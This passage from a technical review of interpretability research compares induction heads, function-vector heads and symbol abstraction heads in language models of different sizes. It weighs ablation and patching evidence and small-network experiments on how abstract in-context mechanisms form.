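| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
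| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The ordinary models depended more on these heads than the models with copying practice did. Sabry and Belz suggest that early practice produces several heads that can replace one another.

The two experiments removed different heads, so the losses in the ordinary models do not necessarily contradict Yin and Steinhardt. Sabry and Belz did not exclude FV heads. With only 12 to 24 heads per layer, "the top 2% in each layer" also means one head from every layer, including layers without a real induction head. In the smallest ordinary model, only 3 of the 12 selected heads had a positive induction score. The 17% *gain* from removing random heads suggests that results at this size are noisy. Some of the tasks, such as choosing an item from a list, also have their answers in the prompt.

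Şahin and colleagues made the opposite change, training a 1-billion-parameter model so that copying was rewarded less. They excluded from the loss the 31.7% of training tokens that completed a pair of tokens already seen in the same text. The model was much worse at repeating random sequences, and only one of its 128 heads ever exceeded an induction score of 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

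Its few-shot accuracy averaged 19.5% on 34 tasks that call for more than copying, close to the ordinary model's 20.6%. When none of the examples had the same answer as the query, it outperformed the ordinary model, 22.1% to 15.1%. FV heads still formed, and ablations showed that they still mattered for these tasks, even though the token-loss difference got worse during training. A model can therefore lose much of its ability to copy, and do badly on this measure, without losing the few-shot abilities that depend on FV heads.

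Three tasks with whole sentences as input were an exception to the averages. On these, the model trained to copy less scored 9.4%, while the ordinary one scored 39.2%. But when no example shared the query's answer, the model trained to copy less did better, scoring 18.1% against the ordinary model's 4.7%. The ordinary model seems to have relied heavily on copying labels from the examples. This supports the idea that induction matters more when the answer is one of a few labels in the prompt, as in Crosbie and Shutova's tasks.

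Both models were still weak at many of the tasks, and the main results come from one training run of each kind. A comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

### A replication in newly trained models

Kapl and colleagues repeated the ablations with exclusion in three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens: their ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, the one that grew by duplicating its layers, and a "looped" model that applied a block of layers twice in each forward pass.

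In every model, removing FV heads hurt performance on 19 few-shot tasks more than removing induction heads did, but hurt token-loss difference less. The opposite rankings on the two measures are therefore not specific to the older models that Yin and Steinhardt used.

However, when Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of heads, the grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model did, on both measures. The relative importance of the two kinds of head therefore depends on how a model is built and trained, as well as on its size. The replication used the same method as the original study, so it has the same limitations.

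### What removing heads cannot settle

The comparison between FV heads and induction heads is somewhat uneven. The FV score already measures a head's effect on few-shot answers, while the induction score measures only attention, so it is not very surprising that removing FV heads harms few-shot accuracy more. Selecting induction heads by how much they help the model copy would make the comparison fairer.

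Using separate tasks for selection and testing reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because some of the tasks are similar. The FV scores used tasks such as translating English into French and naming a landmark's country, and the test included translating English into German and naming a park's country. Heads chosen on those selection tasks would probably help with the similar test tasks even if they didn't matter for few-shot learning in general. The linking tasks are less similar to the selection tasks, so separate results for them would be a better test.

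Backup heads could also make a removed head look unimportant. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that five known induction heads accounted for only 60.8% of a model's ability to copy repeated random tokens. Much of the rest came from related heads whose removal alone had almost no effect. Other heads might therefore have continued to perform induction in Yin and Steinhardt's larger models. But removing induction heads did lower those models' token-loss difference, so the backups cannot have replaced them completely. Removing induction and FV heads together would help show whether FV heads can also take over from induction heads.

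The 2% cutoff is also arbitrary. In Pythia 1B, which has 128 heads, it spares only about three FV heads from removal, while Yin and Steinhardt remove up to 25 others by induction score. Some of those removed could still contribute to function vectors. Removing them would exaggerate the effect of induction heads, so the cutoff cannot explain why that effect was so small in larger models. It is more of a problem for the measured effect of FV heads, because some of them could still perform induction.

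The measured effect of a group of heads can also depend on the metric. Wang removed both the helpful heads and the "cancellers" from a 410-million-parameter Pythia model and tested it on a set of arithmetic rules. This reduced the right label's average log-probability advantage by 0.14 nats but raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points. Accuracy changes only when the model's top answer changes, while the average also includes large shifts on prompts where the answer stays the same.

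*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* points out that ablation measures how much a component matters but not how it affects the result. Wessel investigated this by combining ablation with function vectors in Gemma 2-2B. Adding a function vector for the ABA rule to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 1% to 86%. Removing seven symbolic induction heads as well still left ABA accuracy at 65%, and it made no difference for ABB. The vector could therefore largely replace what these heads normally supply. Removing nine retrieval heads instead reduced accuracy to 13% for ABA and 29% for ABB. The model still had the rule but could no longer use it to produce the right word.

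## The smallest pretrained models in which each mechanism has been found

In Pythia 70M, the smallest model in Yin and Steinhardt's ablations, FV heads mattered no more than induction heads did. Either the model lacks the mechanism, or it has a version too weak for the tests to detect clearly. The table lists the smallest models pretrained on ordinary text in which researchers have found each kind of head.

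| Mechanism | Smallest model with a positive report | Largest model with a negative report | Apparent gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token induction heads | Two-layer models; Pythia 70M | None | None |
| FV heads and function vectors | Pythia 70M (weak), GPT-2 Small | Pythia 2.8B; also Gemma 3 models | Below 70 million parameters |
| Concept induction heads | Pythia 6.9B; OLMo-2-1B on a related pronoun test | Llama-3.1-8B on the pronoun test | Original test outside 6.9 to 8 billion; any test below 1 billion |
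| Symbol abstraction heads | Gemma-2 2B | GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | Families other than GPT-2 below 2 billion |
| Symbolic induction and retrieval heads | GPT-2 Small (124 million) | None | Families other than GPT-2 below 2 billion |

Token induction heads are the reference case because they are about as strong in small models as in larger ones. *Reading Without a Reader* reports a head with an induction score of 0.869 even in Pythia 70M, and Yin and Steinhardt found similar scores at every size they tested. Small models can therefore form specialised heads, so a general inability to form them doesn't explain why a small model lacks some other mechanism.

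### FV scores do not rise with size

FV heads mattered more in the larger models that Yin and Steinhardt studied, but FV scores showed no clear trend with size. The table includes six of their twelve models. For the last column, they gave each model prompts with shuffled labels and added a function vector built from the top 2% of its heads.

| Model | Heads | Head dimension | FV scores | Does the added vector restore accuracy? |
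|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 48 | 64 | Very low | Mostly, but accuracy is low anyway |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 256 | Among the highest | Mostly |
| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 128 | Among the highest | Mostly |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1,024 | 80 | Intermediate | No |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 128 | Intermediate | Mostly |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,024 | 128 | Very low | Mostly |

The low scores in Pythia 70M and Llama 2 7B probably have different causes. An FV score is a gain in probability, so it depends on how well the model can do the task. Suppose that correct examples raise the right answer's probability from 0.04 to 0.10 in a small model, and from 0.15 to 0.45 in a larger one. A head that restores a tenth of this gain in each model scores 0.006 in the small one and 0.03 in the larger one. Dividing each score by the gain from correct examples would remove this effect, but Yin and Steinhardt report only the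 raw scores.

Llama 2 7B can do the tasks, and its function vectors work. Each vector sums the outputs of about 20 heads, so small contributions could still have a large effect together. This fits the idea that larger models spread a task over more heads. Yin and Steinhardt instead suggest a difference in architecture, and say this needs more experiments.

### Why the width of a head might matter

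Yin and Steinhardt propose that FV heads are stronger in models whose head dimension is high for the model's size. A head's dimension is the length of its value vector. A head of dimension 64 adds a mix of 64 fixed directions to the residual stream. With 256 directions, a head may be able to specify a task with less help from other heads.

Some of their models make natural pairs for checking this idea, because they have the same number of layers and heads:

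- Pythia 1.4B has heads twice as wide as those of Pythia 410M (128 against 64), and its highest FV score is much higher.
- Pythia 6.9B has wider heads than Pythia 2.8B (128 against 80). The added vector works in the first and fails in the second.
- Llama 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B have heads of the same width, but Llama's FV scores are much lower.

The first two pairs fit the proposal, although the model with wider heads is also the larger one in both. The third pair shows that something else matters too. The proposal also works better with absolute head width than with head width relative to model size. Pythia 6.9B has about 19 dimensions per billion parameters and Pythia 2.8B has about 29, so relative width ranks the two models in the wrong order.

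Models with wide heads often have few of them, and having few heads could by itself raise the scores. Pythia 1B has an eighth as many heads as Pythia 2.8B. If the same computation is spread across all the heads that can do it in both models, each of those heads does a larger share in Pythia 1B.

Wang found a similar peak at 1 billion parameters in experiments on artificial rules. One family of rules mostly compares digits with a threshold, and the other tests whether the digits' sum is divisible by some number. The table shows how much the right label's log-probability advantage changes, in nats, after zeroing the helpful heads alone or together with the "cancellers" that favour the wrong label.

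| Model | Threshold rules: helpful heads | Threshold rules: both groups | Divisibility rules: helpful heads | Divisibility rules: both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | −0.25 | 0.00 | −0.39 | −0.14 |
| Pythia 1B | −0.56 | −0.43 | −0.99 | −0.78 |
| Pythia 1.4B | −0.32 | −0.13 | −0.49 | −0.38 |

Removing both groups from the 410-million-parameter model would therefore make the mechanism look absent for the threshold rules. The cancellation also depends on the method, since removing both groups raised the loss by 0.17 nats when Wang replaced the heads' outputs with their averages instead of zeros. The peak at 1 billion parameters may partly reflect the number of heads again, because the nine helpful heads for the threshold rules are 7% of the heads in that model and only about 2% in the smallest one.

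### Function vectors that fail in capable models

Pythia 2.8B is the only one of the twelve models in which adding the vector did not restore most of the accuracy, yet it does represent tasks in a form that can be moved between prompts. When Hendel and colleagues overwrote one of its hidden states with a task vector, its accuracy at naming a person's language rose from zero to 82%, the same as with examples. They chose the best layer for each model, while Yin and Steinhardt always added the vector a third of the way through the model. The failure may therefore come from the layer, from adding the vector instead of overwriting the hidden state, or from the choice of heads.

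Results in newer models are also mixed. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* reports that function vectors did not trigger tasks in zero-shot prompts in Gemma 3 models. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), function vectors for capitalising a word reached 100% accuracy in an instruction-tuned Gemma-2 model but 6% in a base Mistral model. The respective figures were 100% and 48% for capital cities, and 100% in both models for past tenses. The Mistral model's perfect score on past tenses shows that it has the mechanism, so its failure at capitalising must have a narrower cause.

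A similar reversal appeared before anyone had defined FV scores. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) found vectors in GPT-2 Medium that made the model apply a function such as uppercasing. In GPT-J, which is more than 15 times larger, uppercasing worked very well, but past tenses and capital cities gave weaker results. According to the paper, settings such as the layer often have to be chosen separately for each model.

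Function vectors are better described as weaker in small models than as absent, and even the weakness may only reflect how well these models do the tasks. Pythia 70M is the only model that might plausibly lack function vectors, but its few-shot accuracy is too low to tell.

### Concept induction heads below 7 billion parameters

The four models Feucht and colleagues studied all have between 6.9 and 8 billion parameters, a range too narrow to show any effect of size. The amount of training varied much more, and Llama-3-8b had the most, at over 15 trillion tokens. Feucht and colleagues guess that the two copying routes were least distinct in Pythia-6.9b because it had the least training. If so, a small model with a lot of training might separate the routes better than a large one with little.

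Trinley and colleagues' study of pronouns seems to be the only later test in a much smaller model. It used instruction-tuned models and looked for heads that link an occupation to its pronoun. In the OLMo-2 family, zeroing the selected heads did less damage in larger models. But the 11 heads zeroed in OLMo-2-1B are a much larger share of that model's heads than the same number in OLMo-2-7B.

Llama-3.1-8B is the negative case, since zeroing its selected heads did no more harm than zeroing random ones. But Trinley and colleagues also searched for the link without assuming that it belonged to particular heads. They trained a rotation of the hidden states to isolate directions that carry the link, then swapped the values along those directions between two prompts. The prompts were designed to separate the link from stereotypes and from the tendency to repeat the latest pronoun. OLMo-2-1B produced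 the pronoun that the swap should give in 79% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 75%.

Llama therefore seems to have the link at about the same strength as the smaller model, but not concentrated in a few heads that an ablation can identify. This is not conclusive, because a search with trained directions can find effects that the model doesn't normally rely on. But it suggests that a negative ablation result can mean that a mechanism is spread out rather than absent or weaker.

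Nobody appears to have run the original test, which uses words like "waxwing" that split into several tokens, on a model with fewer than 6.9 billion parameters, so we don't know whether smaller models lack concept induction heads in the strict sense. But the pronoun results make it unlikely that a model needs several billion parameters to link a word to related information and fetch the two together.

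### The three-stage circuit in 13 models

The strongest evidence that some models lack a mechanism comes from tests of abstract rules. Yang and colleagues applied their patching tests for the ABA and ABB rules to 13 models from four families, with ten examples in each prompt. All nine models from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families completed the patterns almost perfectly and had significant heads of all three kinds, in the expected order of layers. The four GPT-2 models did poorly on the task, and Yang and colleagues found no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads in them.

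The table shows the highest score of any head, read approximately from the scales of Yang and colleagues' heatmaps. The scores are changes in logits, as in the original experiment on Llama-3.1 70B, which used two examples. A dash means no head passed the significance test.

| Model | Symbol abstraction | Symbolic induction | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (124 million) | – | 2.4 | 2.0 |
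| GPT-2 Medium (335 million) | 0.15 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-2 Large (774 million) | 0.04 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | – | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 1.6 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 1.2 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.8 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.2 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.4 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 |
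| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

GPT-2 has part of the circuit. Even GPT-2 Small has significant symbolic induction and retrieval heads, and GPT-2 XL's best symbolic induction head scores higher than any in Qwen2.5 or in Llama-3.1 70B. A head that always promoted the first word of the unfinished line, whatever the rule, should not get such a score, because Yang and colleagues patched from ABB to ABA and from ABA to ABB and averaged the results, so its effects would roughly cancel. Some information about the rule must therefore reach the end of the prompt in GPT-2, even though the tests found almost nothing that extracts it.

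When Yang and colleagues analysed the two rules separately, each GPT-2 model had a few significant symbol abstraction heads for ABA, with scores of up to about 0.24 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.1 in the others, but none for ABB. Their conference slides state that symbol abstraction heads "rarely emerged" in GPT-2, which is more cautious than calling them "absent".

The scores also don't grow with size in families where the heads clearly exist. In all three newer families, the largest model has a lower top score for symbol abstraction than the smallest. Qwen2.5 72B, which does the task almost perfectly, reaches only about 0.4, less than twice GPT-2 Medium's best score for ABA. This comparison is rough because logits can have different scales in different models. But a model can clearly have a working mechanism even if its best head has a low score.

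### What the GPT-2 comparison leaves mixed

Yang and colleagues suggest that symbolic mechanisms may appear only above a certain model size or amount of training data. Their comparison can't separate the effects of these two factors, and several other differences between GPT-2 and the newer model families could also matter.

The four GPT-2 models help isolate the effect of size, because they share a design and training data while their size grows twelvefold. Symbol abstraction shows no upward trend with size among them. GPT-2 XL, the largest, has no significant heads when the two rules are averaged, while GPT-2 Medium has some. Size could still explain the difference between GPT-2 and the newer families if symbol abstraction requires a threshold between 1.5 and 2 billion parameters, but it would be quite a coincidence for the threshold to fall exactly in the gap between them.

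*Training data.* OpenAI trained GPT-2 (2019) on far less text than the newer models. The amount of training can greatly change a model's heads, even at a fixed size. In *From Copying to Composition* (2026), the direct contribution of heads that favour copying in OLMo-2-7B peaked at 0.71 nats after 9 billion tokens and fell below 0.10 by 336 billion. The kind of text may also matter. Code and tables repeat a layout while the words change, much as ABA prompts do, and the newer models' training data probably included more of both.

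Li and Webb found symbol abstraction heads in a network with GPT-2 Small's configuration that they trained only on such patterns. GPT-2's design therefore does not prevent these heads, and 12 layers are enough for this one task. But architecture may affect how easily a test can find the heads. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared token induction scores in three Pythia and three Qwen2.5 models. High scores were scattered across many heads in the larger Pythia models and concentrated in fewer heads and layers in Qwen2.5. The paper attributes the difference to Qwen2.5's grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values, though the two families also differ in their training data.

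Yang and colleagues' significance threshold, which guards against chance results, makes their test less likely to detect a mechanism that a model spreads across many heads. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads and Gemma-2 2B has 208. Suppose the threshold is 0.08 and ten heads each contribute 0.05. The test would detect none of them, although together they contribute 0.5, more than the best single head in Qwen2.5 72B.

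Patching has little behaviour to change in a model that can't complete the patterns, so it can miss the circuit. But the circuit can still be found when accuracy is poor, as Wessel's one-example results in Gemma 2-2B showed. GPT-2's failure at the task is therefore not enough to explain the missing heads. More likely, the weak first stage causes the failure, or both have the same cause.

GPT-2 appears to have symbol abstraction heads for ABA, though much weaker ones. Tests found none for ABB, but they examined only one head at a time. GPT-2 clearly has the later stages. Training data is the most plausible cause of the difference, since the evidence counts somewhat against architecture and against a smooth effect of size.

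### Comparisons that could separate the causes

A better test would use one family of models trained on the same text in the same order, and Pythia comes close to this. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes Pythia as a family of models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data, with up to 154 saved checkpoints per model and repeated training runs with different random seeds. Researchers could compare the final models to measure the effect of size, compare checkpoints of one model to measure the effect of training, and use the repeated runs to estimate how much of any difference is due to chance.

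For function vectors, the seven Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt studied already provide the first of these comparisons, but their head dimension varies irregularly, so they don't completely isolate the effect of size. There seems to be no similar comparison for the three-stage circuit or for copying multi-token words. The Pythia models were also trained on only about 0.3 trillion tokens, so they can't show what a small model learns from 15 trillion.

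Testing small models from newer families could help show whether GPT-2's result is due to its size. *Architecture, Not Scale* measured token induction in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, about the size of GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, but the smallest Qwen2.5 model in Yang and colleagues' comparison has 7 billion. If the two small models had clear symbol abstraction heads, a minimum size of 2 billion parameters could not explain GPT-2's result. If they did not, size would become the leading explanation.

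Either version of the test should patch all the heads in a layer together as well as one at a time, and report the scores of heads that miss the threshold. Yang and colleagues patched whole layers in Llama-3.1 70B. Doing the same in GPT-2 would show directly whether symbol abstraction is missing or is divided among heads that each score below the threshold.

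## What makes abstract mechanisms form in small networks trained from scratch

Researchers who train small networks on artificial tasks can change one factor at a time, which is rarely possible when comparing pretrained models. Li and Webb did this for the ABA and ABB rules and concluded that the diversity of the training data mattered more than the architecture.

### A network that learns only ABA and ABB

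Each of Li and Webb's prompts contains a three-token example followed by the first two tokens of a second, with no separator. If the rule is ABA, the network should predict "spoon" after "lamp river lamp spoon cloud". If the rule is ABB, it should predict "cloud" after "lamp river river spoon cloud". The real prompts use four different arbitrary symbols drawn at random instead of words, so the rule can't be inferred from any single token. The main network has the same configuration as GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers of 12 heads and about 86 million parameters.

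After training, the network had three symbol abstraction heads in an early layer, which worked much like those in large models. It stored the two query tokens in separate subspaces at the final position, one for each role, instead of using symbolic induction and retrieval heads as large models do. Later layers then rotated these subspaces if the rule required it.

For example, suppose the horizontal axis holds "spoon", which has role A, the vertical axis holds "cloud", and only the vertical axis affects the output. Under ABB, the network can leave this state unchanged. Under ABA, a quarter turn moves "spoon" onto the vertical axis.

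Li and Webb tested this account with linear decoders. They trained each decoder on states from one rule to detect whether the first query token was the right answer, then tested it on states from the other rule. The decoders always followed the token's role in the first five layers and the right answer from the eighth layer on. The states also moved along an arc from layer to layer, as they would under a rotation. However, neither result comes from an intervention, so the evidence for the rotation is weaker than that for the symbol abstraction heads.

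### Swapping one role for another

To measure how abstractly a network represents roles, Li and Webb replaced one role with the other at the third token and checked whether the answer changed. Let z(ℓ) be the residual stream at that token after layer ℓ:

e_A(ℓ) = average of z(ℓ) over ABA prompts

e_B(ℓ) = average of z(ℓ) over ABB prompts

For a new ABA prompt, they made this change at every layer:

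z(ℓ) ← z(ℓ) − e_A(ℓ) + e_B(ℓ)

For an ABB prompt, they swapped e_A and e_B. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network then gives the opposite rule's answer.

Each average covered 1,000 prompts, and both sets used the same tokens, so the difference between the averages contains almost no information about particular tokens. Suppose z is (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), where the last entry identifies the token. If e_A is (0.9, 0.1, 0) and e_B is (0.1, 0.9, 0), subtracting e_A from z and adding e_B gives (0.1, 0.9, 0.4), which changes the role but keeps the token. This can only work reliably if the network represents roles similarly for all tokens.

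A low flip rate is harder to interpret because the swap affects only the third token. A network could instead carry all three example tokens to the final position and compare them there, in which case the swap would have little effect even if the comparison were abstract.

A high flip rate might also overstate the strength of the network's own signal, because the residual stream carries each layer's change forward and the next layer's swap adds to it. But the same procedure produced no flips in some networks, so the procedure's strength alone doesn't explain the high rates.

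### Four kinds of data diversity

Li and Webb varied the training data in four ways. The table shows the flip rates, which they usually measured when a network first reached 95% accuracy.

| What varied | Less diverse | More diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens: 0%; 100 tokens: 5% | 500 tokens or more: close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |
| Distinct training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
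| Tokens tied to one role | All tokens: near 0% | No tokens: 98% |

The result for the number of training examples is the least surprising. Networks trained on very few examples memorised them and failed on new prompts, so they had not learned the rule in any form. In the other comparisons, networks with low flip rates still solved new prompts of the kind they had trained on.

In the last row, half of the tied tokens appeared only in role A during training and the other half only in role B. If all tokens are tied, the third token's identity reveals the rule, so the network doesn't need to compare tokens. Li and Webb exposed this shortcut by reversing the roles at test time. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, networks trained with full bias failed on the reversed prompts. With a larger vocabulary, networks passed the test at every level of bias, perhaps because comparing two tokens is easier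 to learn than thousands of separate links between tokens and roles.

The comparison between two and ten rules also changed pattern length. The two rules, ABA and ABB, have three tokens each, while the ten rules, such as ABABA and ABCCC, have five. The higher flip rate may therefore come partly from the longer patterns.

With 50 or 100 tokens, a low flip rate rose sharply if training continued long after the network had solved the task. Li and Webb suggest that these networks begin with a solution based on the statistics of single tokens. But in unbiased data, single tokens carry no information about the rule, so the network must already be comparing tokens. It might learn a separate comparison for each token, which is feasible for 50 tokens but much harder for thousands. It might also compare tokens at a position that the swap doesn't affect.

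Diversity had similar effects on a second task, in which the network had to link names to attributes. For example, the answer after "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" is "tall". The swap in this task exchanged the internal tags that link each name to its attribute. The flip rate was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens and close to 100% with larger vocabularies. Tying every token to one role lowered the flip rate from 100% to 44%.

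There is also a theoretical reason to expect vocabulary to matter. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, studied networks that assign a number to a pattern, such as +1 for "AA" and −1 for "AB", and must do the same for symbols that never appeared in training. For a simplified one-layer transformer, they proved that the error is, with high probability, at most

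C √(log(1/δ) / n) + C √(1/ρ)

Here n is the number of training samples, δ sets the allowed chance of failure, and C is a constant for the task. The diversity ρ is one divided by the probability that the most common symbol appears in a sample. More samples shrink the first term, but shrinking the second requires more varied symbols.

Each of Li and Webb's prompts contains four tokens from a vocabulary of size V, so ρ would be V/4. Increasing V from 50 to 500 would reduce √(1/ρ) from 0.28 to 0.09. This comparison is rough because the theorem concerns numerical labels instead of next tokens. It also doesn't predict the sharp rise in flip rate between V = 100 and V = 500.

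### Why a smaller network formed the mechanism sooner

Li and Webb also trained a much smaller transformer, with two layers, two heads per layer and 0.53 million parameters, on the 50-token version of the task. When it first solved the task, its flip rate was already 96%, compared with 0% for the 86-million-parameter network. The large network solved the task much earlier in training, but its flip rate took about 6.5 times as long to rise as its accuracy did.

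Li and Webb's explanation is that the small network lacks the capacity for the less abstract solution. If a network doesn't have room for a separate comparison for every token, it has to find one comparison that works for all of them. This is plausible, but the experiment compared only two networks, which differed in depth, width and number of heads. It also used the smallest vocabulary. With vocabularies of at least 500 tokens, the large network's flip rate rose together with its accuracy.

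Small networks can therefore represent roles abstractly. Gemma-2 2B, the smallest pretrained model with clear evidence of symbol abstraction heads, has thousands of times more parameters than Li and Webb's small network. But a network trained only on ABA and ABB can devote all its capacity to them, while a language model has to learn them alongside everything else in its training text, where they probably improve few predictions. Size could still matter for language models, because a larger model has more room for mechanisms that are rarely useful.

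The small networks also formed only the first of the three kinds of head in the three-stage circuit, while GPT-2 has clear heads only for the later two stages. Li and Webb suggest that the later heads may need more varied rules, or more uncertainty about which rule applies. If GPT-2's first stage is weak because of a lack of diversity, that lack is unlikely to be in its vocabulary, which has about 50,000 tokens.

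### What an architecture allows and what training finds

Li and Webb changed three features of the transformer that might help it handle symbols. Flip rates stayed at 100% when each position had its own MLP weights, and when queries, keys and values shared weights. Replacing the dot product in attention with a small neural network lowered the average flip rate to about 90%.

Li and Webb then removed attention by training a plain MLP with 17 million parameters that received all the tokens at once. It reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, but needed about 40,000 training steps to learn the task, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. Because the MLP doesn't process positions separately, the swap had to change its whole hidden state. The flips show that the MLP represents the rule consistently across tokens, but not that it has anything like a symbol abstraction head. Li and Webb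 leave open how the MLP works.

Li and Webb's result is compatible with a proof by Boix-Adserà and colleagues that classical MLPs cannot learn such patterns for symbols absent from training, however much data they receive, because Li and Webb tested new combinations of familiar tokens. Their MLP also gave each token the same initial vector at every position. Boix-Adserà and colleagues also proved that very wide transformers can classify patterns of unseen symbols but fail to copy an unseen symbol to the output.

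Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, also found that attention isn't essential. Their MLPs, like their transformers, switched from memorising tasks to learning from the prompt as the training data became more diverse. On several tests of relational reasoning, such as finding the odd one out, the MLPs did better than transformers for the same amount of computation. However, the inputs were points in space, where distance already shows similarity, which isn't true of arbitrary tokens. A plain MLP also failed at in-context regression with more than 26 examples.

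Even if an architecture can carry out a symbolic procedure, training may not find it. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) avoided this uncertainty by setting the weights directly instead of training the network. In one example, the prompt shows "the program was translated by a compiler" rewritten as "translated (a compiler, the program)", and the network must rewrite a new sentence in the same way. The main tests used random symbols so that knowledge of English could not help.

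They wrote a symbolic program for this task as a series of rules, each with a condition and an action, and built a compiler that turns the program into transformer weights. At each position, the residual stream holds variables such as the symbol and its slot in the template. Matching queries with keys tests a rule's condition, and the value vectors carry out its action. The network fills a slot in the answer by attending to the part of the new sentence with the same slot label, whatever words it contains, much as a retrieval head does.

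Unlike an ordinary transformer, the network has all-or-nothing attention and no MLPs. Smolensky and colleagues also proved that their programming language can express any computable function. They stress that their results concern what a transformer can compute, not what it can learn. The construction therefore shows that a close relative of the transformer can process symbols exactly, but it isn't evidence that trained language models do so.

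### Longer templates and symbols without fixed meanings

Al-Saeedi and Härmä (2025), in *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models*, trained small transformers on eight-digit patterns. The template AABBCCAC, for example, can produce 33117737 and 66227767. Each sequence contained four versions of one template, and the networks had to predict the last digit of the fourth. The test used templates that had not appeared in training.

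| Layers | Heads per layer | Accuracy on the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | All four runs failed |
| 2 | 4 | Two runs perfect, two at 96–98%, one at 60% |
| 3 | 2 | Three runs perfect, two at about 98% |

In some runs, accuracy rose suddenly at about the same time as a bump in the loss curve. Al-Saeedi and Härmä found what they call an abstraction head in the successful networks they examined. When the network predicts a digit in a later version, this head attends to the corresponding digit in an earlier version, usually the first.

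This is weak evidence of abstraction. All versions have the same length, so the head could find the corresponding digit just by counting positions. The network would still have to infer that a 3 in the first version means a 6 in the second, and the attention pattern doesn't show how. Al-Saeedi and Härmä did not remove or patch the head. In a second experiment that listed each version's digits in advance, some networks solved the task without developing such a head.

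*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) used a task that requires more than locating a position. The task involved mathematical groups, which are sets with an operation that combines any two elements into a third, as when adding hours on a clock. Each training sequence listed up to 200 facts such as "kb = i", and the letters stood for different elements in every sequence. A four-layer transformer learned to predict missing results almost perfectly, even for eight-element groups it had not seen in training.

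Many answers could be copied from an earlier fact, and a single head did most of this copying. When the prompt contained "ck = f" but not "kc = f", the same head could copy the answer from the reversed fact. Todd and colleagues also tested questions with both facts removed from the prompt. Accuracy on these questions stayed low early in training and then rose abruptly.

The network had learned at least two other strategies. One is to recognise the identity element, which leaves every other element unchanged. If "dc = c", then d is the identity, so "dp" must be p. Another is elimination. If "xb = g", then "xy" cannot also be g, because multiplying x by different elements gives different results. The network was between 92% and 100% accurate on prompts designed to test these two strategies, but only about 60% accurate when it had to chain several facts together.

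These strategies depend on an element's relations to others, since the letters have no fixed meaning. The study shows that such training can produce these strategies, but Todd and colleagues did not vary the diversity of the data, so it doesn't show how much diversity is needed.

### Recognising a stored task or working out a new one

A network can also respond to examples by identifying which of its training tasks they belong to. *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta et al., 2025) studied how this ability develops in a two-layer attention network with an MLP on top, trained to label items under three tasks. For instance, "dog" might be labelled "red" in the first task, "blue" in the second and "green" in the third. Each prompt gave four labelled items from one task and then a different item as the query, so the network could not copy the query's label from the examples.

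Training went through three phases:

1. **No context (30–40% accuracy).** The network used only the query. It had learned the possible labels for "dog" but had to guess among the three tasks.
2. **Partial context (about 75%).** It also attended to the labels in the prompt, but ignored which items they belonged to.
3. **Full context (100%).** The first layer combined each item with its label, and the second layer collected these pairs at the query. The pairs show which task applies.

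Labels alone help in the second phase because they can rule out an answer. Suppose there are only two tasks, and every item has its own label within each task. If "dog" must be "red" or "blue", and another item in the prompt is already "blue", the answer is "red". With K items and four examples, this happens with probability p = 4/(K − 1), and otherwise the network guesses:

accuracy = p + (1 − p)/2

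This gives 79% for 8 items and 56% for 32, and trained networks restricted to this circuit closely matched these predictions. The circuit still works when the labels in the prompt are shuffled. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that similar circuits explain why language models often do well even with randomly labelled examples.

The phases depended on the data. With a single task, accuracy rose in one step. When items of the same kind varied too much to memorise easily, the network skipped the first two phases. Using two heads per layer made the accuracy curve smoother, but the attention patterns still changed abruptly. Similar changes could therefore occur in a large model even if its loss curve is smooth. In the pretrained GPT-2 XL, attention from labels to their items was strongest in early layers, and attention from the query to the labels was strongest in later ones. This matches the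 third phase, but the measurement averages over all heads and doesn't show that the model relies on such a circuit.

A network can store all of its tasks when there are only three. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied what happens as the number of tasks grows. Their tasks were Markov chains, random sequences in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities. A two-layer transformer received part of a sequence and predicted the next state.

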